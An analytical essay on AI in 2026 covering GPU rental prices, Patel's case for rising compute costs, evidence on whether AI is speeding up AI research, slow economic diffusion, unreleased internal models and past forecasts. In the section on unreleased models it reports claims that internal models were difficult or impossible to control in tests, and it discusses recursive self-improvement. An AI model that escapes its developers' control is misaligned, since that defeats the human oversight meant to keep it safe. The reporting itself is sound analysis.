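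Sources that follow a single series show smaller increases. BCG's figures rose by 35% from late 2025 to April 2026, and Patel's by a little over 40% from February to July. According to 潘, Silicon Data's chief executive told reporters around mid-2026 that older Nvidia chips had risen in price by more than 20% over a year and had then levelled off for a month. So rents on older chips had probably risen by between 20% and 40% by mid-2026, which is still remarkable for a chip nearly four years old, and they have swung widely since.

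### Whether a dollar bought less computing

Whether price-performance also worsened depends on the newer chips. According to Nvidia's specifications, a B200 does about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so dividing the B200's rental price by 2.3 gives the price of one H100's worth of arithmetic.

| | Renting an H100 | The same arithmetic on a B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $1.96 | n/a |
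| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | $2.93 |
| 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | $4.14 |

The cheaper option therefore went from $1.96 or less to about $2.95, and a dollar bought roughly a third less arithmetic than it had a year earlier. If the B200 was already the better deal in late 2025, the amount a dollar bought fell by even more. The exact figure is unreliable because the comparison switches indices, but price-performance for renters got worse in 2026. It was still much better than in early 2024, when the same arithmetic cost $8.

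Counting only 16-bit operations understates the B200's value for some work, because the B200 has more memory than the H100 and can also calculate with 4-bit numbers. A company that gets four times as much done on a B200 as on an H100 would have paid $1.69 for an H100's worth of work in September and $2.38 by late November, so computing became more expensive for that company too.

AI itself may not have become more expensive. One reader of Patel's essay pointed out that the amount of computing needed for an answer of a given quality keeps falling, and may fall faster than the price of computing rises. EconoTimes links to a report that paid use of AI models climbed in November while the average price of using them fell, so someone who followed only the price of AI services would have missed the rise in hardware rents.

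### Patel's case for much higher prices

According to Patel, Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and would probably reach an annual rate of $100 billion to $150 billion by the end of 2026, yet the computing available to leading developers was only tripling each year. If both trends lasted another year, Anthropic's revenue would reach about $1 trillion a year on three times as much computing. He didn't claim this would happen, but asked what would have to be true if it did.

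His argument rests on an identity:

revenue = K × p × s / (1 − m)

K is the amount of computing a developer has, p is the price of a unit of it, and s is the share used to serve customers rather than to train new models. The margin, m, is the share of revenue left after paying for the computing that serves customers. For example, if a developer spends $10 billion on computing, uses half of it to serve customers and has a margin of 80%, its revenue is $25 billion.

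If revenue grows tenfold and K threefold, the other terms must together grow by a factor of 3.33. Patel thought all of them had been changing. Anthropic's margin had risen from 40% in 2025 to probably over 80% on Fable, its newest family of models. OpenAI had spent about a quarter of its computing budget on serving customers in 2024, and Patel guessed the share had since risen to at least half.

The rise in margins would by itself triple revenue, since computing's share of each dollar of revenue fell from 60 cents to 20, and this accounts for nearly all of the missing factor. Patel's figures mix companies and years, and the margin on one family of models may not apply to all of Anthropic's sales. Still, the figures suggest that the past year's growth can be explained without a rise in the price of computing.

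For the next year he expected prices to do more. Margins are harder to raise from 80%, and developers don't want to take computing away from training, because their investors are paying for better models. Here are some combinations that would produce the missing factor:

| | Share of computing that serves customers | Margin | Price of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins only | stays at 50% | 80% to 94% | unchanged |
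| Prices only | stays at 50% | stays at 80% | 3.3 times higher |
| Some of each | 50% to 60% | 80% to 85% | 2.1 times higher |
| Mostly share and margins | 50% to 75% | 80% to 90% | 1.1 times higher |

Patel finds margins in the mid-90s implausible unless one or two developers are far ahead of everyone else. However, the last row has a margin of only 90%, and computing becomes just 11% more expensive. These results also depend on revenue growing tenfold. If it grows fivefold instead, prices would need to rise by only 4% with the modest changes to share and margin in the third row.

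His argument about supply is stronger. He breaks the yearly tripling of computing into better chips (1.4 times), new factories (1.2 times) and AI taking advanced factory capacity from other products (1.8 times). New factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which he expects to be scarce until at least 2030. AI will also soon run out of capacity to take from other products, because its share of N3 can rise only from 60% to 100%. That is a factor of 1.67, less than one more year's increase at the current rate. After that, computing would grow only through better chips and new factories, by a factor of about 1.7 a year instead of three. Shulman described the same limit in 2023, when he said resources could move into AI this quickly only once.

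### The $250,000 chip

Patel's figure of $250,000 a year for an H100 that could do a software engineer's work comes to $28.54 an hour. He called it fifteen times the spot price, which implies a spot price of about $1.90 an hour. That is closer to the low of the previous winter than to other measures from the summer of 2026. His figure is less than eleven times Ornn's early August price of $2.69 and a little under ten times November's $2.95.

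The price would have to rise almost tenfold to get from $2.95 to $28.54 an hour. This gap doesn't refute him, because no H100 yet runs an AI that can replace an engineer. Even at Nebius's advertised rate of $4.50, renting an H100 for a year would cost about $39,000.

One reader objected that Patel had confused value with price. A chip may produce work worth $250,000, but its rent depends on who keeps the money. If many developers offer equally good AI engineers, they will undercut each other until customers get most of the benefit. The reader compared this with Bitcoin mining, where adding machines doesn't create more bitcoins, so each machine earns less as others join, until its income barely covers its costs.

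The comparison works only while people can add machines. The same reader accepted that if factories, memory or power limit the supply of chips, whoever controls the scarce item can keep charging more than it costs to produce. Competition between developers reduces their margins before it reduces rents, since they all need the same chips. Cheap Chinese models with downloadable weights add to this competition, but they run on GPUs too. In Patel's identity, if margins fell, prices would have to account for more of any given revenue growth, although cheap rivals would also make tenfold growth less likely.

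Patel himself raised a better objection, that each engineer would be worth less if there were millions more. He doubts it because skilled immigration generally doesn't lower wages in the long run, as people specialise and invent new things to do. But immigrants also spend their wages, which creates work for others, and they arrive far more slowly than a program can be copied. Another reader thought an AI engineer's value might fall to $50,000 a year, or $5.71 an hour, which is still almost twice the November rent. So rents could rise a long way even if Patel's figure is five times too high, provided that the AI is good enough and chips stay scarce.

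Customers may also find ways to use less computing. One reader noted how quickly Google's small Gemini Flash models had improved at programming, and expected developers to put much more work into small models if rents soared. Other customers will stop renting. According to 潘, an investor in a GPU rental company worried that above a certain price, its core customers' businesses would no longer work. Patel also expects some customers to drop out, and thinks AI-generated short videos will be among the first uses to go.

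If he is right about prices, competition between developers will also change. Suppose one model needs an hour on a GPU for a job and a weaker one needs two. At $3 an hour, customers would pay up to $3 extra for the better model. At $20 an hour, they would pay up to $20 extra, so the leading developer could charge far more for the same technical lead. Newcomers without revenue would have to pay the higher rent to train a model, which could reduce the number of developers in the race.

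### Memory, factories, power and credit

Prices rose in 2026 because buyers wanted more and sellers could supply less. The supply shortages also came largely from AI.

The cost of some components in Nvidia's servers swung by up to 40% in a week, according to reporting by *The Information* that 潘 summarises. Memory had the largest effect. One buyer said the price of his racks was rising 2% to 3% a week, and another paid 10% to 15% more than he considered normal. A full rack of 72 GB300 systems cost about $5 million, or $70,000 per system.

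These costs explain only part of the increase in rents. If $70,000 is 15% above a system's normal price (about $61,000), the extra $9,000 adds 35 cents an hour over three years. Nebius's price for a B300 rose by $3.40, from about $6.10 before its first increase to $9.50 in October, so the extra cost would account for a tenth of the rise. Even if the system had become a third more expensive, the extra cost would account for only a fifth. An H100 installed in a data centre in 2023 already has its memory, so its rent can rise only because the alternatives have become scarce or expensive, or because people have found more valuable uses for it.

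Shortages can raise rents more by limiting how many servers can be built than by making each one more expensive. AI demand contributed to this shortage, which also made AI hardware more expensive. 潘 reports that memory makers were raising prices on products from Apple's Macs to Nvidia's GPUs. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) cites the market researcher IDC, which says AI takes about half of available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025, and sales of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14%. In 2021, by contrast, AI developers had bought too few chips to have much effect on what others paid.

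The largest buyers also planned to spend much more in 2026. Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is as much as $740 billion. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the 2025 total at about $410 billion. Not all of this money goes on AI, but chip factories cannot increase their output by nearly as much in one year.

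Electricity is a small part of what a GPU costs to run. In the example near the beginning, power for an H100 came to 10 cents an hour, so even doubling the price of electricity would barely affect rents. Finding a building with power is harder than paying for the electricity. BCG reports that only 1% of data-centre space is vacant and that customers have committed to about 92% of new capacity before it is built.

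Credit is a similar case. According to BCG, data-centre companies borrow at relatively high rates because lenders don't know what a GPU will be worth in a few years. If a company borrows the full $30,000 for a chip and repays it steadily, it owes half that amount on average. An interest rate four percentage points higher then costs it $600 a year, or 7 cents an hour, which would barely affect the rent. Refusing the loan has a larger effect, because the chip never reaches the market. Credit may matter more from now on, since The Next Web reported in October that the building boom had left Alphabet and Meta spending more cash than they took in.

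Demand from AI is therefore the main cause of the price increase, and it also caused much of the shortage of memory and buildings. Small supply problems made the increase larger and more erratic than it would have been with spare factory capacity.

### A warning that came late

Whether rents rose early enough to warn anyone depends on who was supposed to take the warning.

The rise in H100 rental prices came too late to warn programmers. Coding agents had become dependable for many of them by December 2025, when rents were at or near their lowest. Anyone who had watched rents over the previous two years would have concluded that excitement about AI was fading, but in that time the time horizons METR measured for AI models grew from minutes to hours. Anyone watching graphics card prices in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, would have made the same mistake.

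Rents reacted late partly because developers can hide a shortage from their customers. According to BCG, AI companies kept their subscription prices flat and responded to shortages with usage limits and slower service. In April 2026 Anthropic began charging large customers for each unit of text they used, citing the shortage of computing. Long contracts also delay the reaction, since a developer that has fixed its rent for three years doesn't need to bid in the spot market until it needs more computing than its contract covers. Queues and usage limits might have given an earlier warning than prices did.

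The timing was better for people outside the industry. BCG's figure had risen by a third by April 2026, five months before the White House accord and well before AI had transformed most kinds of work. Officials who noticed could have inferred that customers were finding AI more valuable and that chips would become harder for developers to get. But they could have learned more from the developers' revenue, which had been growing quickly for longer. Rents were useful mainly as confirmation, because people were paying more for old equipment with their own money.

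Hardware rents did not predict the AI race. Google declared its "code red" in December 2022, more than three years before the rise in rents that began in 2026.

### Rivalry or ordinary demand

Even a developer with no competitors would rent more chips if its customers wanted more AI, and that would raise rental prices. Evidence of rivalry would be purchases that make sense only because a competitor might otherwise get the chips or the customers.

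Suppose a developer pays $3 to reserve an hour of GPU time and earns $6 from that hour if it is needed. The developer should reserve any hour it has at least an even chance of using. If running short would also send customers to a competitor, at a further cost of $6, it should reserve even hours it has only a one-in-four chance of using. The extra reservations then raise rents, even though nobody is doing more computing.

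There is some evidence of this. BCG says that developers sign long contracts well before they know how much computing they will need, partly because they fear not being able to "keep up with competitors". Customers of Nebius had reserved tens of thousands of GPUs for the first half of 2028, according to an investor quoted by 赵, and when the company auctioned time on Nvidia's newest chips, bidders paid 15% to 20% above its previous highest price. Some businesses were using as little as 5% of the GPUs they had rented or bought, though BCG thinks the leading AI developers waste much less. All of this could also be ordinary caution, since a company that expects a shortage will buy early whether or not it fears its competitors.

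One of the largest known deals looks more like trade than a desperate race. Google was renting its chips from SpaceX at about twice the spot rate, and SpaceX was also renting to Anthropic, according to Patel. Google paid about $900 million a month for 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GPUs, or about $11.20 per GPU-hour. By late November the implied rent on a B300 had risen almost to that level. SpaceX also develops AI, and it would be unlikely to rent these machines to its competitors at any price if it believed that the first company to build superhuman AI would win everything.

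## 2023 to 2026: whether progress itself sped up and how far it spread

AI progress has sped up only if doublings now take less time than they used to. Steady doubling already brings more change each year than the year before, so higher rents and more useful agents do not prove a speedup.

A rising growth rate in total revenue can mislead, because it can occur even when each company grows at a constant rate. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in 2026 up to the time he wrote. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company starts with $100 and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another starts with $5 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 3.8-fold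 in the first year, 4.3-fold in the second, 5.4-fold in the third and 7-fold in the fourth.

A real acceleration needs a cause, and the usual candidate is AI that helps to build the next AI.

### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff ranks AI systems by effective compute, which is the computing used to train them multiplied by the efficiency of their software. An algorithm that gets the same result from half as much computing doubles effective compute. Effective compute also grows when companies spend more and when chips improve. In the model, impressive AI attracts money for larger training runs, and AI that can do some research tasks speeds up work on chips and algorithms. The next system then arrives sooner and can do a larger share of the research.

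How long the takeoff lasts depends heavily on how much more effective compute an AI needs to do 100% of cognitive tasks than to do 20% of them. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's estimates ranged from 10 times to a billion times as much and clustered around 10,000 times, but he had little evidence to base them on. The difference in brain size between less and more able people suggested a gap of under tenfold, while the hundredfold gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 looked too small.

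His median was about three years from 20% to 100%. He expected effective compute to grow about tenfold a year for a while anyway, and at that rate a 10,000-fold gap would take four years to close. The narrow gap therefore accounts for much of the speed. AI's contribution to research matters more once companies can no longer multiply their spending every year.

In one rough calculation, Davidson estimated how large that contribution could become. If 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He assumed a doubling would take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years, by the time AI could do everything a person can. But training such an AI takes far more computing than running it, so a tenth of the computers used for training could run about 100 million copies. If each did one person's work, the next doubling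 would take two weeks, though Davidson's own rounded answer was a month.

A hundred million copies would probably achieve much less than that, because they would duplicate each other's work and have to wait for training runs to finish and factories to make chips. Davidson included both problems in the model. Scott Alexander tried different settings in an online version and found that most changes moved the date of the explosion but didn't prevent it. The "conservative" preset did prevent it, but he couldn't work out which of its many assumptions was responsible.

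Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula that makes the effect of bottlenecks easier to see. Let α be the share of research tasks that AI can do, x the amount of AI labour as a multiple of the human staff, and σ a measure of how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Total research, as a multiple of what the people could do alone, is then

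[α^(1/σ) × x^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

With Tadepalli's value for σ, 0.61, this gives:

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to 10 times the staff | AI labour equal to 100 times the staff |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 4.3 times | 5.5 times |
| 75% | 9 times | 23 times |
| 90% | 11 times | 68 times |

When AI can do half of research tasks, ten times as much AI labour adds little, because people still have to finish the other half. When AI can do 90% of them, the same increase multiplies research output by about six. Progress could therefore speed up modestly for years and then much more quickly, even without a sudden jump in what AI can do.

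### When the loop sustains itself

More chips would speed up AI research whether or not AI did the research. Forethought describes a stricter case, a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating on a fixed number of chips. Whether that could happen depends on how quickly returns diminish, since researchers find the easy improvements first.

Suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Whether the next doubling comes sooner depends on how much extra research it needs. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If r is above 1, doubling the research more than doubles the output, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down. Here is how long each doubling takes, in months, if the first takes a year:

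| r | First | Second | Third | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 192 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 3 |

Economists can estimate r from past data. For example, if software efficiency doubled every 15 months while total research effort took 20 months to double, r would be 20/15, or about 1.3. Forethought cites OpenAI's finding that image-recognition programs needed one-eighteenth as much computing to run in 2017 as in 2012, which is a doubling about every 15 months. Forethought concluded in 2025 from several such measurements that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put r above 1.

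Forethought assumed that AI already did all the research. In Tadepalli's model, people may still do some of it, so the model needs two conditions. Each unit of computing must do more research, or there will be too few AI researchers. AI must also keep taking over tasks, or the remaining human work will slow everything down. Each condition has its own version of r, and the smaller of the two determines the result.

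Tadepalli's central estimates were 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but the 95% interval for efficiency ran from 0.45 to 2.52. The loop sustained itself in 49% of his simulations. That share rose from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of those gains differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about them.

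Passing the threshold would not necessarily bring rapid change either. If r is 1.07, each doubling is at most about 4% shorter than the one before. If the first doubling took a year, it would take more than twenty years for the doubling time to approach zero. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments, which could slow progress further. Forethought considers both obstacles and thinks developers might work around them by making experiments and training runs more efficient.

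### Measuring the effect on AI research

In the best-known experiment on AI and programmers, METR had experienced open-source developers do some tasks with AI and others without it between February and June 2025. They took about 20% longer with AI, though they thought it had saved them time. METR started a larger experiment in August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that its results were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and they were probably the people it helped most. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't accurately time people who ran several agents at once. The first experiment measured only how early 2025 tools affected experts working on software they knew well, and neither experiment covered AI research.

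The developers' mistake about their own speed is a reason to distrust surveys. METR (2026) thought the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on asking employees how much AI helped them, provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people answer such questions poorly.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that agents in its research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. The Rundown AI points out that this measures how long agents run, not how much useful research they produce. Experiments per researcher also reached a record, but OpenAI noted that it had much more computing power than in 2025, which would allow more experiments in any case.

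Success rates are more informative. OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that in October agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

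In a hypothetical example of how much time this might save, a researcher gives an agent 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, spends half an hour checking each result and redoes the failures.

| | Checking | Redoing failures | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | n/a | 300 hours | none |
| 23% success | 50 hours | 231 hours | 281 hours | 7% |
| 46% success | 50 hours | 162 hours | 212 hours | 42% |

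If such tasks make up only half of the job, the speed-up at 46% success falls to 17%. The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers hand over. It understates the agents' improvement if researchers give them harder work as trust grows, and overstates it if researchers learn to avoid the agents' weaknesses.

OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can fit this description and still fail often on shorter tasks, because a person supervises its work. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and people still did nearly all of the high-level planning.

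The amount of code that researchers write is an even weaker measure of their progress. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that a large increase in code implies a much smaller increase in research. If coding took half of a team's time and then took none, the team could spend all its time on the other half and finish twice as many projects, which would need twice as much code. If the team wrote eight times as much code, most of the extra must be going into things that were not worth writing before, such as tests of less promising ideas. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

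METR came closest to measuring progress itself. For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, its staff worked at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the speedup on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

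Other reasonable ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. Part of the apparent acceleration may therefore reflect Anthropic catching up, or a peculiarity in how its older models scored. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the change. If progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI raised it by two-thirds. If the true figure is 1.4 times and AI's share is the same, AI raised the pace by about 30%.

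The benchmarks cover well-defined tasks, and improvement on messier work may be slower. Naam found that the time horizon in OpenAI's internal data grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts suggest. His figures include tasks that may have been impossible, and he acknowledges that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI.

Progress at Anthropic has probably sped up, and probably in part because of AI. Mowshowitz emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. But METR measured a developer whose computing supply was growing, so we can't tell from its estimate whether self-improvement would sustain itself on a fixed number of chips.

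### How far AI has spread

People have taken up AI quickly. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the total at 1.2 billion. PPC Land reported that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier. ChatGPT's growth has slowed because it had already reached much of the world's online population.

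User counts don't distinguish someone who asks for a recipe once a week from someone who runs agents all day. OpenAI has some evidence of heavier use. The number of individual Codex users who are not software developers grew 137-fold after August 2025, from a small base. In May 2026, more than 70% of users asked Codex for something that would take a person over an hour, though this figure doesn't measure how often it succeeded.

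Even specialists use AI mainly for a few parts of their work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. The scientists had signed up for a special ChatGPT plan, so they were probably keener on AI than their colleagues. Of those surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Faster reading will not bring many more discoveries if experiments still take as long as before.

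The problem is clearest in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the top of that range, programmers did more than twice as much coding for each release as before. Each release may have been better, but downloads did not rise to match, so there is little sign that customers benefited much. Faster coding does not save time on review, testing or deciding what people want.

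Gains of this size would hardly show in national statistics. Shulman puts American software at close to half a trillion dollars a year, so a 30% rise in the industry's output would add about 0.5% to a $30 trillion economy, probably over several years. Growth in American output per hour averaged about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 but exceeded 3% in 2010, so an economist could easily miss an increase this small.

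Daron Acemoglu made a similar calculation for the whole economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI would profitably take over about 4.6% of tasks within ten years and make them about 14.4% cheaper, which would raise productivity by 0.66% in total. His method is sound for small changes, but his figures came from studies of early chatbots. If AI could take over 40% of tasks and halve their cost, the same calculation would give a 20% gain. AI will therefore have little visible effect on national statistics until it takes over a much larger share of work.

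### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect this slow spread to continue. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) calls AI normal in the same sense as electricity and the internet, so it can be normal and still important. The paper distinguishes between better AI methods, useful products, and the changes that people and organisations must make to benefit from those products. For example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took decades.

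Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because people will want evidence that it is safe. They also doubt that the number of users shows how far AI has spread. One survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They think a jump in AI test scores would lead to gradual change outside the laboratory, leaving time for laws and institutions to adapt.

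Others, including Davidson, also expect a long delay. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The wording of the questions probably explains some of that 69-year gap.

The best reply is that AI can transform AI research without spreading anywhere else. A developer needs no regulator's approval to use its own model, and its staff are unusually willing to change how they work. OpenAI's median researcher made modest use of coding agents in January 2026 and by August was using more than $600 worth a day at list prices. If better AI speeds up AI research enough, capability could advance a long way while hospitals are still testing last year's systems. Agents can also use software designed for people, so a company may not have to rebuild as much as a factory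 owner did.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that research also has bottlenecks, and OpenAI's uneven success rates support this. Even in software, one of the easiest industries for AI to enter, releases rose far less than coding did. So far their view fits the wider economy well, but it fits the leading developers less well, because AI use there has grown quickly and progress seems to have sped up. Adoption could stay slow elsewhere while these developers continue to progress rapidly, in which case people outside them would know less and less about what the best systems can do.

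### Models the public cannot use

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) said that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search. Anyone could have learned that AI could do more by trying a newer model, but in 2026 the leading developers also had models that outsiders couldn't try.

Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, "Model 2", in an August risk report and said it was noticeably better at many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, but the company had no plans to release it. The improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, and Anthropic said it routinely trained exploratory models that it did not intend to sell. OpenAI released Astra only partially, at first limiting its strongest cybersecurity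 abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

By November the gap between internal and public models seemed larger. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed they could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

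Her sources were anonymous and didn't say how large the gap was, so its size remains uncertain, but it is well established that the gap exists because some of the results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down even if doing so hurt the company.

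Progress can look sudden to the public when the delay between developing a model and releasing it grows. Suppose a developer's best model doubles in ability every four months. If the public always gets each model four months late, it sees the same steady doubling as the developer. If the developer then releases nothing for a year, the public sees no change for twelve months and then an eightfold jump in a day. Concern about safety now gives developers a reason to lengthen the delay.

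The public may also learn what an unreleased model can do from a security incident, a leak or a scientific result such as the Riemann proof. The breach of Hugging Face involved unreleased models, and outsiders first learned from it what those models could do.

Independent measurements close only part of the gap. The latest capability update by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models. METR's staff agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published that opinion on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date. If AI research is speeding up, each year more progress will happen during a delay of that length.

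Keeping a model internal does not slow research, because staff can use it to build the next one. Restricting internal use may also achieve less than it seems to. In the week after OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August, the share of its analysed training hardware working on models of that class fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed hardware. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for developers to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

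More disclosure would make a surprise less likely even if releases stayed rare. OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to report how far AI has automated their research. Sarma and colleagues consider the extent of this automation the most relevant early sign of a rapid gain in capability, and suggest that governments revise their plans if AI starts doing more than half of AI research. They expect companies to be reluctant to report it while their competitors do not. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

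## 2021 to 2026: forecasts compared with what happened

Since 2021, several groups have collected written forecasts of AI progress with probabilities attached. These forecasts are better evidence of what people expected than their memories, which are subject to hindsight bias. Most of the forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, offered prizes to professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind for predicting the best scores AI would achieve on four tests each June from 2022 to 2025. They had to give probabilities for the whole range of scores, not just a single guess. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported the first results:

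| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from mathematics contests) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool AI) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that models would score as high as they did on MATH and MMLU. They had not expected a MATH score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that forecast was optimistic.

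Google's Minerva model set the MATH record, with results published on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, slightly below the forecast. A single system had therefore made almost four years' expected progress, which counts against the claim that capability grows in small steps. But a reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that researchers had hardly tried any systems on MATH before. AlphaGo's leap also came when a large company made the first serious attempt at a neglected problem.

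Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, so Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

Steinhardt then published his own forecasts in July 2022, adding up the gains he expected from larger models, better prompts and other sources. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reported that the best scores in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH, slightly below the middle of his range, and 86.4% on MMLU, somewhat above it. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. People who studied the subject closely could therefore make good forecasts a year ahead, at least on these two tests.

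GPT-4 had set the MMLU record. One Hypermind participant commented on Steinhardt's post that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score months before the public did. People with access to unreleased models therefore already knew some of what surprised the other forecasters.

### Specialists and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 89 experts on existential risks and 80 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Participants worked in teams and tried to persuade each other. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they gave to what AI went on to achieve:

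| Result | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, the specialists' probability for all four together would be about 65 times the superforecasters'. That exaggerates the difference, because one better language model can raise several scores at once. The specialists did better on every question, but they still considered each result less likely than not.

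The superforecasters were too optimistic about some technologies, as were the specialists. Both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to be capturing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually were. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The typical member of each group did not beat a simple program that extended existing trends. Combining everyone's forecasts helped a lot, but the combined forecast didn't beat the program either. This supports the claim that AI progress could be predicted from trends, but only weakly, because most of the questions were not about AI and many concerned things that change slowly.

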